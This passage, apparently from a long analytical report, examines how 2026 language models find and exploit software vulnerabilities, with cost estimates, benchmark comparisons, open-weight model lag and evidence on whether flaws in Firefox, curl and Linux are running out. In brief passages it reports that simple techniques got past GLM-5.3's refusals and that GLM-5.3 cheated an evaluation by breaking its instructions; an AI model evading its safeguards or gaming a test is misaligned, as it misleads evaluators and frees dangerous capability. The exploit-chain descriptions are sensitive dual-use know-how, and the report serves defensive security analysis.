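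The comparison is correct for legitimate traffic, whose numbers are always close together. OpenBSD checked that the end of an acknowledged range was plausible but did not check the start. That omission is normally harmless too, since acknowledging bytes −5 to 10 has the same effect as acknowledging bytes 1 to 10. Each part of the code looked acceptable by itself, and a reviewer had to consider three parts together to see the problem. Provos had reviewed the code, committed it and forgotten about it, and OpenBSD's unusually thorough audits also missed the error.

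Random testing was also unlikely to find the flaw. When Provos reproduced the flaw, only two numbers out of 4.3 billion triggered it, and the list had to contain exactly one gap. A model then wrote a small fuzzer for the affected function alone, and the fuzzer covered the possible numbers in seconds. Fuzzing could therefore have found the flaw at any time if someone had suspected that function and tested it separately.

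Provos's reproduction is weaker evidence than the original discovery, because Provos already knew the flaw existed. The first run produced a correct report but no proof, since the container could not start OpenBSD. Producing the crash required a stronger model and some manual steering.

### The price of the lucky run

The run that found the SACK flaw cost less than $50, but someone who did not know where the flaw was would have had to pay for all thousand runs, at an average of up to $20 each. If one run in a thousand finds the flaw, the expected cost is about $20,000, or 400 times the cost of the successful run.

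The $20,000 estimate is rough because it rests on one success in a thousand runs. If the runs were independent and equally likely to succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate would be about one in 40,000 to one in 180. At $20 a run, the expected cost of a success would be between $3,600 and $790,000. But the runs started from different files, and a searcher who already knew which file to read would pay much less.

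The cost per finding is more useful to a defender who wants to fix everything. If the several dozen other findings from those runs come to about forty, each cost roughly $500. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost about $10,000 and found several important vulnerabilities. Provos puts one investigation of a moderately sized program at $30 to $150, depending on the model. These figures cover model fees but not the cost of having people check the findings.

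### Failures that stay out of the write-ups

Reporting only the best run distorts the price, just as reporting only selected software distorts the success rate. In *What AI Security Research Looks Like When It Works*, Fort proposes asking of any large total whether the software was critical or an easy target, whether independent maintainers confirmed the findings, and whether official releases included the fixes. Fort was responding to a competitor's announcement, but the questions apply equally to AISLE.

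One commenter on Fort's OpenSSL post suspected that OpenSSL is an unusually messy program, and repeated a claim that none of the 12 flaws affected BoringSSL, Google's version of the same library. AISLE also found flaws in other well-reviewed projects, such as curl, which partly answers this doubt. Another commenter, an academic, suspected that people who build such systems roughly know what they will find and design the system to find it. That doubt is harder to dismiss without a list of the searches that found nothing.

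Disclosure rules also limit which flaws researchers can describe. Carlini and colleagues could describe fewer than 1% of their findings in April, because maintainers had not yet patched the rest. They chose examples they found particularly interesting, so the OpenBSD flaw is probably not typical of what the model finds.

This selection cannot create a flaw that was not there. Even if the model had failed on every other program, the OpenBSD case would still prove that decades of expert review can miss a remotely triggered crash. But selection hides how often such searches fail. Lbath and colleagues graded systems by the share of their reports that hold up, because people can check every report but cannot count the flaws that a system misses in real software. A system whose reports are 90% correct might have found nearly all the flaws in a program or only one in a hundred.

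Heelan's test on the known Linux flaw is the only one of these cases with a measured miss rate, and o3 missed the flaw in 92 of 100 runs. If the runs were independent, 36 of them would have had a 95% chance of finding it at least once. But Heelan knew what to look for, and a researcher who doesn't know that can't tell when to stop running the model.

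## Comparisons of weaker and stronger models on the same targets

One model's results on real software cannot show whether the model is good at finding vulnerabilities or the vulnerabilities were easy to find. Running two models on the same code helps because both face the same flaws, including those nobody knows about. The ratio of their results therefore gives some measure of the difference in their ability.

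### Anthropic's two tests

Carlini and colleagues regularly test Anthropic's models on about a thousand open-source projects from the OSS-Fuzz collection. They give a model one run at each of roughly 7,000 entry points into the projects' code and grade the worst crash it causes on a five-step scale. The scale runs from a basic crash at step 1 to a complete hijack at step 5, in which an attacker chooses the instructions the program runs next.

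Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each reached step 1 between 150 and 175 times, step 2 about 100 times and step 3 once. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected organizations, caused 595 crashes at steps 1 and 2, a handful at steps 3 and 4, and ten complete hijacks. If the older models' counts for steps 1 and 2 do not overlap, Mythos Preview caused a little over twice as many crashes at those steps as either older model.

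Ten hijacks is a small sample, but Mythos Preview is unlikely to have produced all ten by luck. If it and Opus 4.6 were equally likely to produce each hijack, Mythos Preview would produce all ten only about once in a thousand such tests. The ten targets were also fully patched, so the model could not have copied the flaws from existing fixes to those projects.

In the other test, Carlini and colleagues gave models known flaws and had them try to write working exploits. Opus 4.6 had found the flaws in the JavaScript engine of Firefox 147, the part of the browser that runs the programs in web pages, and Mozilla had fixed them all in the next version. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times, and 29 more times it gained control of a processor register, a large step toward an exploit.

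The target was a test program that imitates the process in which Firefox handles a web page, without the sandbox and other protections of the complete browser. Carlini and colleagues do not say exactly how many attempts each model had, so the ratio of 181 to 2 is only a rough measure of the change in the success rate.

### Why exploits rose far more than crashes

An exploit usually works only if several steps succeed in a row. For the FreeBSD file-sharing flaw, the model had to learn the server's identity number and approximate start time, then build more than 1,000 bytes of instructions out of fragments of existing kernel code. Only 200 bytes fitted in one request, so the model split the attack across six requests. Opus 4.6 could also exploit this flaw, but only with human guidance.

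If an exploit has eight steps and a model gets each one right half the time, it completes all eight in one attempt out of 256. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes all eight in 43% of attempts, about 110 times as often, although it is less than twice as likely to get any single step right. Real steps are not equally hard, and models can go back and retry, but a moderate general improvement could still produce a jump like the one in the Firefox test. Carlini and colleagues say that Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview specifically for this work, and attribute the gain to better coding, reasoning and autonomy.

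A jump in models' ability to exploit flaws matters even if they find no more flaws than before. Attackers have to exploit the flaws they find, while defenders have to fix them. A model that finds and fixes flaws well but rarely exploits them therefore favours defenders, and Anthropic described Opus 4.6 this way a month before it announced Mythos Preview. Once a model can also write exploits, every known but unfixed flaw becomes more dangerous, including those that fuzzers and older models found. Dave Aitel considered people who can turn flaws into weapons the scarce resource, but the Firefox result suggests that models can now do much of that work, at least for flaws of this type.

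Exploits also help defenders. A working exploit proves that a flaw is real and serious, so maintainers can spend less time on false reports and fix the worst flaws first.

### Was the improvement real?

Anthropic designed, ran and graded both tests, and it sells the models. Epoch AI, an outside research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It combined about fifteen security benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation, into one index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some early comparisons had found the two models nearly equal, partly because they used an unfinished version of Mythos Preview.

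Developers themselves reported some of the benchmark scores in the index, but the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also found an improvement over earlier models in its own tests. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports the largest gains in simulated attacks with many stages, which is consistent with small improvements at each stage compounding over a long chain.

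Epoch AI could not establish how much better Mythos Preview was than older models at finding flaws. At 21 notable organizations, the number of newly recorded high and critical vulnerabilities was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free use of its models, so the organizations may have found more because they searched more. An older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. The lead maintainer of curl had already used several AI tools on the code before Mythos Preview. The maintainer accepted only one of the model's five findings as a vulnerability and saw no evidence that it found more, or more advanced, problems than those tools had.

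curl is a single, heavily audited project, so it shows little about neglected software. It does show that the benefit of a stronger model depends on how much searching other tools have already done.

### Benchmarks that have run out of room

The CyberGym benchmark is saturated, meaning that the best models score too close to the maximum for it to separate them any longer. It contains 1,507 past vulnerabilities. A model reads a description of each flaw and must write an input that crashes the old version of the program but not the patched one. About 5% of the descriptions are too vague to identify the flaw, so Epoch AI treats 95% as the highest possible score and suspects that the true maximum is lower. In August, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, had scored 84.5%, ahead of Claude Fable 5. Scores this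 close to the maximum are poor evidence about which model would do better on harder work.

*SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also criticizes CyberGym's design. CyberGym's tasks use fuzz targets, so a model can succeed by adjusting the bytes of one file without working out how an attacker would reach the flaw. The task descriptions can name the faulty function. The automatic grader also rejects valid inputs that reach the same flaw by a route the developers' patch left open.

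SEC-bench Pro has 344 flaws in the JavaScript engines of Chrome and Firefox and in the Linux kernel. Each submitted input is run on the vulnerable, fixed and latest versions of the software, and a language model judges whether it triggered the intended flaw. Checked against known answers, 99.1% of the inputs that this judge accepted were correct, and it accepted 97.2% of the correct ones. The work also uncovered two previously unknown flaws in Chrome's engine. Epoch AI found in June that no unsaturated benchmark measured how well models find flaws in source code. SEC-bench Pro does not fill that gap, because it gives the model instructions about a particular flaw.

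Scoring rules can also hide differences between models. One of OpenAI's benchmarks, a set of contest puzzles, counts a puzzle as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeds. A model that solves a puzzle on 20% of its attempts would have a 93% chance of getting credit for it, and a model that solves it on 40% would have a 99.8% chance.

| Benchmark | Task | Results | Room left |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Crash a program, given a description of the flaw | Mythos Preview near the ceiling | Very little |
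| Cybench | 40 contest puzzles | Mythos Preview near the ceiling | Very little |
| SCONE-Bench | Find and exploit flaws in digital contracts | Mythos Preview exploited every one tested | None |
| SEC-bench Pro | Trigger a given flaw in a browser engine or kernel | GPT-5.5 58%, GLM-5 4% | Some |
| CyScenarioBench | Complete attacks with many stages | Mythos 5 37%, Mythos Preview 29%, Opus 4.8 17% | Much, as of June |

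Newer models soon solve harder tests too. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of a 32-step attack on a weakly defended company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI then built harder simulations, the hardest of which, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route through it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt. AISI had switched off the safeguards that restrict the public versions.

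Most benchmarks reuse flaws that are already public, so a model may remember the answer. When Carlini and colleagues had Mythos Preview exploit known Linux kernel flaws, it referred to published walkthroughs in a few cases. They now rely more on searches for unknown flaws, which have no published answers to remember. Models may also break the rules of a test, which a count of correct answers would not show. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an evaluation by the security company Irregular in which GLM-5.3 violated its instructions.

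### How far a scaffold can replace a stronger model

Niels Provos found the OpenBSD flaw again with smaller and open-weight (free to download and run) models. He attributes much of this success to a good scaffold. Epoch AI cites a similar claim by AISLE that even some small open models can recognize several of the flaws Anthropic showcased.

The objection is that recognizing a flaw is much easier than finding it. Someone who already knows about a flaw can point the model to the right code, tell the correct report from the wrong ones, and keep adjusting the scaffold until the correct report appears. In Heelan's experiment, for example, o3 found the known Linux flaw far more often when it read only the relevant code than when it read about four times as much code.

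Searches for flaws that nobody yet knew about provide better evidence. According to Lbath and colleagues, Chrome's developers confirmed vulnerabilities that an agent running on the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 had reported by April 2026, the month Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In October, a published scaffold running on DeepSeek V4 Pro, another open-weight model, searched a company's production code, and 94.5% of its reports were correct. These results show that a weaker model in a good scaffold can find real flaws and report them accurately. Neither result shows how many more flaws a stronger model in the same scaffold would have found.

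A cheaper model can make up for some lack of skill by running more times. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared the costs of Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on tasks that both solved every time. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek $0.28, about one forty-fifth as much. At those prices, if Opus 4.5 found a certain flaw once in ten runs and DeepSeek found it once in 450, either would cost about $125 per success. But a low price doesn't help if the model never finds the flaw, and someone has to check the extra reports. Extra runs also help less with long attacks, where every run can stall at the same step. On The Last Ones, one such attack, DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier and was not among the strongest models even then.

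The scaffold also makes model scores harder to interpret. In SEC-bench Pro, GPT-5.5 ran in OpenAI's coding agent, Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's and the open-weight models in a third, so each score reflects both the model and its scaffold. Opus 4.6 often ran out of time but solved most of the tasks it finished, so a longer limit might have changed the ranking. OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents also found largely different browser flaws, so someone using both would have found more than with either alone.

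### How quickly open-weight models catch up

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview so that defenders could fix important software before attackers had a similar model. The length of this head start depends on how far open-weight models lag behind Mythos Preview, because nobody can withdraw an open-weight model or monitor its use once people have downloaded it.

AISI tested GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each and the same limit for every model on tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes). AISI also ran the model on simulated networks. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2 separately in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch AI's index, and Lbath and colleagues fitted trends to twelve security benchmarks.

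| Estimate by | Open-weight model | Compared with | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Closed models on Epoch AI's index | 6–7 months |
| Lbath and colleagues | Record-setting models since 2024 | Closed models on twelve benchmarks | About 8 months (5.4–10.0) |

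The estimates differ partly because they measure different skills. Open-weight models lag more on long attacks than on short tasks, although AISI considers its evidence on long attacks weaker because it comes from fewer tests. AISI also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, since it made no special effort to get their best performance. It had measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025, so by its figures the gap has narrowed.

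AISI warned in July that it could not predict from its results whether open-weight models would match the large jump of that spring. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did not match it. CAISI and AISI tested the model on ExploitBench, which uses 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine and gives credit for each stage of an exploit. Kimi K3 scored 32%, while the leading US models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder.

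GLM-5.3 came much closer to Mythos Preview. Z.ai announced it on 14 August but withheld the parameters for two weeks to strengthen its safety controls. In a comparison published by Anthropic, GLM-5.3 completed an exploit in 12% of 410 attempts on browser-engine flaws, against 14% for Mythos Preview. If Mythos Preview had as many attempts and all were independent, these results would be consistent with GLM-5.3's true success rate being anywhere from about three percentage points higher to seven points lower. Anthropic has an interest in showing that unrestricted rivals are dangerous, but CAISI reached a similar conclusion in September. It judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber work and, as Lbath and colleagues report, placed it about four months behind the US frontier.

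GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview differ less clearly on the same test than in their safeguards. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got around GLM-5.3's refusals between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques that failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models. In April 2026, an attacker who wanted a model that could write exploits needed access that Anthropic controlled, but by September the attacker could download one.

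## Whether repeated searching uses up the flaws

Now that attackers can run capable models too, defenders can be safe in the long run only if the flaws run out. There was already disagreement about whether they do when people did all the searching.

### What human searchers used up

Eric Rescorla argued that finding flaws protects almost nobody, based partly on reports from a public vulnerability database run by NIST, the US standards agency. Rescorla used the reports to check whether the rate of discovery fell as products aged. Lbath and colleagues summarize the result as no clear depletion of flaws in mature software.

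A steady rate of reports is hard to interpret, because products keep gaining new code, and its flaws can hide the loss of old ones. In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter avoided this problem by tracing each of 140 reported OpenBSD vulnerabilities to the version that introduced it. The study covered fifteen versions over seven and a half years. About 62% of the vulnerabilities were already present in the first version studied. Later code could not add to that original set, so a fall in reports from it would suggest that fewer flaws remained.

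Reports of OpenBSD's original flaws became rarer, and the decline was statistically significant. It was also slow, and half of those flaws took at least 2.6 years to come to light. Most other software probably loses its flaws more slowly, because OpenBSD's developers audit their code unusually thoroughly.

Neither study measured how hard people were searching, and reports can fall because researchers have moved on to a more interesting target. The decline in OpenBSD also covered only flaws that people could find at the time. Provos's error in handling acknowledgements entered OpenBSD in 1998, the year the study begins, and remained for two decades after the study ended.

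### How often two parties find the same flaw

Rediscovery is also evidence of whether repeated searching uses up the flaws, because two people who search a program with few flaws left should often find the same one.

In 2017, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the research institute RAND examined a private collection of about 200 zero-day exploits. They estimated that other people rediscover about 5.7% of such vulnerabilities each year. If that rate stayed constant, a flaw kept secret would have a 56% chance of not being found by anyone else within ten years. The same year, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris studied more than 4,300 vulnerabilities from browsers, Android and OpenSSL and found that between 15% and 20% were independently rediscovered within a year.

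The two figures cover different kinds of flaws. Exploit collectors have reason to prefer obscure ones, and RAND could not have counted a match if the second finder also kept the flaw secret. Herr and colleagues studied flaws reported to vendors, in products that many researchers search at once. In both studies, most flaws had only one known finder, as one would expect if human searchers were sampling a large supply.

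Different people now seem to find the same flaws more often. Of the reports by XBOW's agent that organizations judged genuine, about a third (208 of 641) duplicated an earlier report. In October 2026 three parties reported the same flaw in the programming language PHP within six weeks, and attackers tried to use it before the agreed publication date, according to Lbath and colleagues. In May Linus Torvalds, who leads the Linux project, complained that duplicate reports were swamping the kernel's private security list, according to Slashdot. People who report bugs to the list cannot see each other's messages, so they keep sending the same ones. The kernel's developers now ask people, in the project's documentation, to treat a bug they found with a language model as already public.

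These cases do not give an annual rate that can be compared with the 2017 figures. They are also weak evidence that few flaws remain, because people who use the same models tend to find the same easy flaws first. But frequent collisions make each repair more valuable to a defender, because someone else would probably have found the flaw soon.

### Firefox in 2026

Firefox is the best-documented test so far of whether repeated searching uses up flaws, because its maker, Mozilla, published counts from before and after it began using language models. According to the monthly figures reproduced by Willison, Mozilla fixed between 17 and 31 security bugs in every month of 2025, 258 in total. It fixed 25 in January 2026, 61 in February, 76 in March and 423 in April.

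The rise began when Anthropic scanned the browser with Claude Opus 4.6, which led to 22 fixes in Firefox 148. Mozilla then built its own system on its fuzzing machines, with many copies of a model each searching one file. When Mozilla switched that system to an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, the model found 271 vulnerabilities, all fixed in Firefox 150. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* breaks down April's 423 fixes by source but splits the last 111 only into rough thirds.

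| Source | Bugs fixed in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | about 37 |
| Mozilla's system with other models | about 37 |
| Fuzzing and other internal methods | about 37 |
| Outside reporters | 41 |

Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 flaws as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. It assigns a high rating based on the type of crash and assumes that an attacker could exploit any such flaw with enough effort, so the rating doesn't mean that anyone had built an exploit.

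The second scan found twelve times as many flaws as the first, even though Mozilla had just removed the first batch from the browser. The two counts can't show whether repeated searching is using up the flaws, or how many there are in total, because the model, the scaffold and probably the amount of computing all changed between the scans. Mozilla credits its improved system as well as the better model. The counts do show that years of fuzzing, bounties and expert review had not left Firefox nearly free of flaws. Two of the bugs that Mozilla has described were 15 and 20 years old.

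Mozilla has not published totals for the months after April that could be compared with April's. Its *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q2* (2026) mentions hundreds of repaired flaws but gives no monthly count. Mozilla (2026) lists 58 CVE entries for Firefox 154, released on 18 August, but this figure can't be compared directly with the earlier 423 because four of the entries are roll-ups, each covering an unstated number of internally found bugs. Three roll-ups in Firefox 150 covered 316 bugs in total, so the August total could be anything from about 60 to several hundred.

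Two details in the August list suggest that the supply of flaws had not run out. Outside reporters found up to 49 of the 54 individually listed flaws, compared with 41 in all of April's releases. One of the roll-ups covers bugs also present in Firefox ESR 115, a long-term version that Mozilla first released in 2023. Four months after the April sweep, Mozilla's own staff were still finding flaws that had probably been in the browser for three years.

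### "The defects are finite"

Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* draws a much larger conclusion from the April results. It argues that, until now, makers of well-defended software had fought attackers to a draw. Nobody expected to remove every flaw, so they aimed to make attacks so expensive that only the richest attackers could afford them. Fuzzers missed flaws that a skilled person could find by reasoning about the code, and an attacker could find one with months of expert labour. A model that reasons about code as well as the experts removes this advantage, because defenders can then find the same flaws cheaply.

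The argument also holds only if there is an upper limit on how subtle flaws can be. Otherwise each better model would uncover a new layer of flaws, as AISLE expects. Mozilla says it has seen no bug from the model that an elite human researcher could not have found. It doubts that future models will discover forms of vulnerability beyond human understanding, because people designed Firefox in modules so that others could reason about whether it is correct. Defects in such a program are finite, and Mozilla expects defenders to be able to find them all.

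A program has a finite number of flaws, but that number could still be very large. The claim about an upper limit matters more, and the evidence for it is thin. Mozilla's engineers judged whether a human could have found each bug only after the model had shown it to them, and a flaw is much easier to understand than to find. Nobody had found the 20-year-old bug before then. A model could also find every kind of flaw that experts find and still miss many examples of each kind, as o3 missed the known Linux flaw in most of its runs.

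In a later, more cautious account in May, Mozilla wrote that it had not found all of Firefox's hidden bugs, and that its scans were concentrated on files and functions that people and automated signals had picked out. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, endorsed Mozilla's view that the technology favours defenders, provided they can write patches and get them to users quickly.

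### A count across all software

Firefox is one product with a large and well-paid security team. Lbath and colleagues, who include three researchers at NIST, studied public records for software in general. They gathered 503 statements by AI companies, maintainers, government agencies and researchers about how language models would affect software security, and reduced them to seven expected consequences. They then compared these with more than 300,000 CVE records from the past decade, along with data on exploits, attacks and about 1,400 coordinated disclosures.

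In the first ten months of 2026 the catalogue gained 89,749 CVE records, compared with 39,638 in the same months a year earlier. The monthly count almost quadrupled in 2026, from 4,302 in January to 16,949 in October. The increase covered every class of vulnerability. Six issuers accounted for two thirds of the increase: GitHub, VulnCheck, Oracle, the Linux kernel, Chrome and Microsoft.

The share of records rated high or critical also rose, from 46% in 2025 to 56% in July to October 2026. A change in who issues records doesn't explain this, because the share rose just as much among the issuers that were active in 2025. Part of the rise may continue an earlier trend, since the share among those issuers had already grown from 38% in 2023.

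The age of the flaws matters most for judging depletion. Lbath and colleagues measured age as the time from the release that introduced a flaw to its repair. In the Linux kernel, Windows, open-source packages and other software with dated releases, high and critical flaws at least ten years old appeared six to eleven times as often per month from July to October 2026 as in 2025. Most of the increase came from the general growth in records, but old flaws' share of the dated records also rose by six to nine percentage points. Outside the kernel, the age is known for only 2% to 3% of records.

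Few records name the tool that found the flaw, so the number crediting an AI system is a minimum count of AI-found flaws. That number rose from 268 in all of 2025 to 2,290 in the first ten months of 2026, which is still under 3% of the total. The timing fits the arrival of capable models, but the study cannot show how much of the growth they caused.

The number of flaws covered by a CVE record also varies. Mozilla put 316 bugs into three records for Firefox 150, while the Linux kernel project issues records in bulk. According to Slashdot's *The Linux Kernel Is Approaching 2,000 CVEs Per Release*, the number of CVEs fixed in each kernel release has risen from around 500 to nearly 2,000, often for minor flaws in old or obscure drivers. If the number of records doubles, the number of repaired flaws could therefore have grown by much more or much less.

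### Richer supply or faster draining

A surge of reports may mean that flaws are so numerous that searching barely depletes them, or that searchers are quickly using up a limited supply.

Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws and a new tool finds 10% of the remaining ones each month. It finds 100 in the first month, 90 in the second and 53 in the seventh, and after a year 72% of the flaws are gone. Another program has 100,000 flaws, and the tool finds only 0.1% of the remaining ones each month. It also finds 100 in the first month, but it still finds 99 in the seventh, and after a year only about 1% of the flaws are gone. Because the first month's results are the same, telling the two programs apart requires repeating the same search long enough to see whether the number found each month falls.

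Many new searchers and new models joined the search in 2026, and both helped keep up the number of flaws found. If the number of searchers doubles after six months, the tool finds about 106 flaws in the first program in the seventh month, and the count appears not to have fallen. Lbath and colleagues found that records naming a finder credited 2.6 times as many different people and teams as a year earlier, but there were only 2.1 times as many such records. The number of records per finder therefore fell by about a fifth. This could be an early sign that flaws are becoming scarcer, but 70% of the credits went to first-time finders, who may simply report fewer flaws each.

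In *Approaching zero bugs* (2026), Daniel Stenberg, who leads the curl project, proposed a test that does not require knowing how much effort went into searching. He reasoned that if tools can find nearly all flaws, they will soon clear out the old ones, and people will report only flaws that programmers have just introduced. The age of newly reported flaws and the number of repairs should then both fall towards zero. In April 2026 neither had begun to fall for curl. Stenberg concluded that the project was not close to zero bugs, but conceded that a single project is weak evidence.

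Stenberg's test has one defect when applied to curl, because the graph shows the average and median age of every vulnerability the project has ever recorded, and a handful of new finds would hardly change it. Lbath and colleagues avoid this by comparing the ages of flaws reported in recent months with those from 2025. Their figures point the same way, since old flaws made up a growing share of the dated reports. Lbath and colleagues see no sign of exhaustion so far in the code they could date. A first search of neglected code would also find old flaws, so the result shows that the backlog had not run out by October 2026, but not whether it was shrinking.

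### What happened when people kept searching curl

curl is useful here because so many people have searched it repeatedly. When Mythos Preview first scanned it, the project confirmed one low-severity vulnerability, and many commentators took this as proof that curl was unusually clean. Stenberg attributed the result to decades of steady work and warned that security problems remained, in a post quoted on a link-sharing site (*The pressure*, 2026).

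Many flaws remained in curl. Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, announced 22 security fixes for the October release, after nine in the previous one. The period that produced those nine included July, when the maintainers refused all vulnerability reports so that they could rest. By November the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, about a third of all it has ever recorded. One of them, which a researcher at Anthropic reported in September, could let a malicious server run its own code on the machine of someone uploading a file, though only under conditions the maintainers thought extremely hard to meet. It was the first flaw since 2023 that the project rated high severity.

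A scan can find almost nothing a few months before dozens of flaws are confirmed in the same code. This is partly because each set of fixes prompts new searches. Stenberg writes that as soon as curl announces a set of vulnerabilities, many researchers give them to their models and ask for similar mistakes nearby or gaps in the fixes. Discoveries therefore come in clusters, and a lull between clusters can make it look as if few flaws remain.

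The most recent scan is the only sign that serious flaws in curl may be becoming rarer. On 5 November Anthropic's scanning service for open-source projects sent curl 45 vulnerability reports. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one proposed a fix that would have introduced the flaw it warned about. Ordinary bugs made up 80% of this batch, compared with about 43% of the reports earlier in the year.

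Depletion would produce that shift, with the tool still finding mistakes but few that matter. The shift could also have occurred because the project had recently raised its standard for calling something a vulnerability, or because the service may label too many bugs as vulnerabilities. Stenberg does not expect the high volume of reports to fall within the next several months.

### Will the surge end?

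Some people in charge of large codebases expect repeated searching to use up the flaws. Lbath and colleagues attribute this expectation to Linux maintainers who met in October 2026 and to Heather Adkins, a Google security executive who posted a graph of the idea in August. On this view, the surge in reports is a backlog from decades of code that nobody searched well, and once models have searched it, only flaws in new code will be left to find. Lbath and colleagues point out that this assumes flaws are sparse. They sketch a scenario, based partly on what followed the introduction of fuzzing and audits, in which reports peak and then halve every 10 to 24 months.

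Google's fuzzing record suggests that repeated use of any one method brings diminishing returns, since discoveries in each project fell quickly and then levelled off. But language models later found flaws in the same projects, so a sweep with 2026 models might be followed by few discoveries only until a better model comes out. Stenberg accepts that fixing more flaws leaves fewer behind, if developers keep up. Nobody knows whether future tools will find 10%, 100% or 1,000% more bugs than today's.

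Gaynor, who works for Anthropic, thinks that repairing flaws one at a time is the wrong way to eliminate them. Gaynor once helped a team with an old program of a few hundred thousand lines in which every database query was open to SQL injection. The team wrote one function that handled a query and its data safely, then moved every query to it without reviewing each one, often by search-and-replace. They also added an automatic check that rejected any code that queried the database another way. This removed thousands of vulnerabilities in a week or two, including those nobody had found, and kept them from coming back.

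Linux maintainers have also removed undiscovered flaws by deleting code. In April 2026 LWN, a news site for Linux developers, described proposals to drop old network drivers and the code for amateur radio rather than handle the reports that models were producing about them. According to TechSpot, maintainers later removed a batch of drivers and the whole subsystem for ISDN, an obsolete type of telephone connection, which had contained dozens of recorded vulnerabilities. Deletion works for code that almost nobody uses, but the kernel still has about 40 million lines.

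### New code

Finding and fixing every flaw in a program would not keep it free of flaws if its programmers kept adding new ones. curl merges about eleven changes a day, and each repair can introduce a new problem. Stenberg also finds that the fixes models suggest are sometimes incomplete or wrong.

The same tools can check new code before release. Mozilla plans to have its system scan each change as developers submit it, and expects this to work at least as well as scanning whole files. If it does, far fewer flaws could remain. Suppose programmers add ten flaws a month and searchers remove a tenth of the existing ones each month. The number of flaws settles at 100. If a scan catches eight of every ten new flaws before release, the number settles at 20.

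But AI also makes it cheaper to write code. If the team in this example used AI to write five times as much code of the same quality, the number would return to 100. Some of the extra code will be copies of existing programs. In November someone published a Rust version of curl. Agents had converted the original 185,000 lines of C into 340,000 lines of Rust for a reported $8,600. Stenberg notes that the original project fixed more than 200 bugs in the three weeks or so this took, and that the copy has none of those fixes.

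Mozilla acknowledges a related risk in a footnote to its claim that defects are finite. The claim depends on people being able to understand the code. If AI writes more of it, programs could become too complex for people to follow, and the difficulty of the bugs could grow at least as fast as the ability to find them. The 2026 counts can't be used to test this because they mostly cover flaws that people wrote years ago. It is also unclear how well AI tools can search closed-source products from outside. Schneier, in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, expects them to be good enough soon, which would open up a large stock of code that outsiders have barely searched.

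## Which defenses still hold when search is cheap

Owners of large programs cannot count on finding and fixing every flaw soon, so they need defenses that work while flaws remain. Most current defenses date from when people did the searching, and automated search weakens some of them more than others.

### Friction and hard barriers

Friction makes an attack tedious, whereas a hard barrier makes a step impossible unless the attacker finds a further flaw. Carlini and colleagues expect mitigations that work mainly through friction to become much weaker, because many copies of a model can get through tedious steps quickly. They still recommend hard barriers. Four mitigations come up repeatedly in the cases below:

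- Address randomization loads a program at a different place in memory each time it starts, so an attacker who can overwrite memory does not know what lies where.
- Non-executable memory makes the processor refuse to run instructions from memory that the program can write to, so an attacker cannot simply send in code and run it.
- A stack canary is a secret value between a buffer and the saved location of the next instruction. The program stops if an overflow has changed it.
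- A sandbox runs risky code in a process with few permissions, so taking over that process gives little access to the rest of the machine.

These mitigations depend on one another. Non-executable memory does not stop an attacker from chaining together fragments of code already in the program, as the FreeBSD exploit did, but address randomization hides where those fragments are.

FreeBSD did not randomize its kernel's location. It used canaries, but its compiler setting added them only to functions that contain arrays of characters, and the programmer had declared this buffer as an array of integers. A stricter setting would have covered it. Carlini and colleagues write that they might have judged the overflow unexploitable from the source code alone, since a reader would expect a canary there, but the working exploit showed that there was none.

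The only remaining obstacle was an identifier that each request had to carry, which would slow an attacker but could be guessed in at most 4.3 billion tries. Mythos Preview found that another service on the same machine gave anyone nearly all the information needed to work out the identifier.

### Linux in April and October

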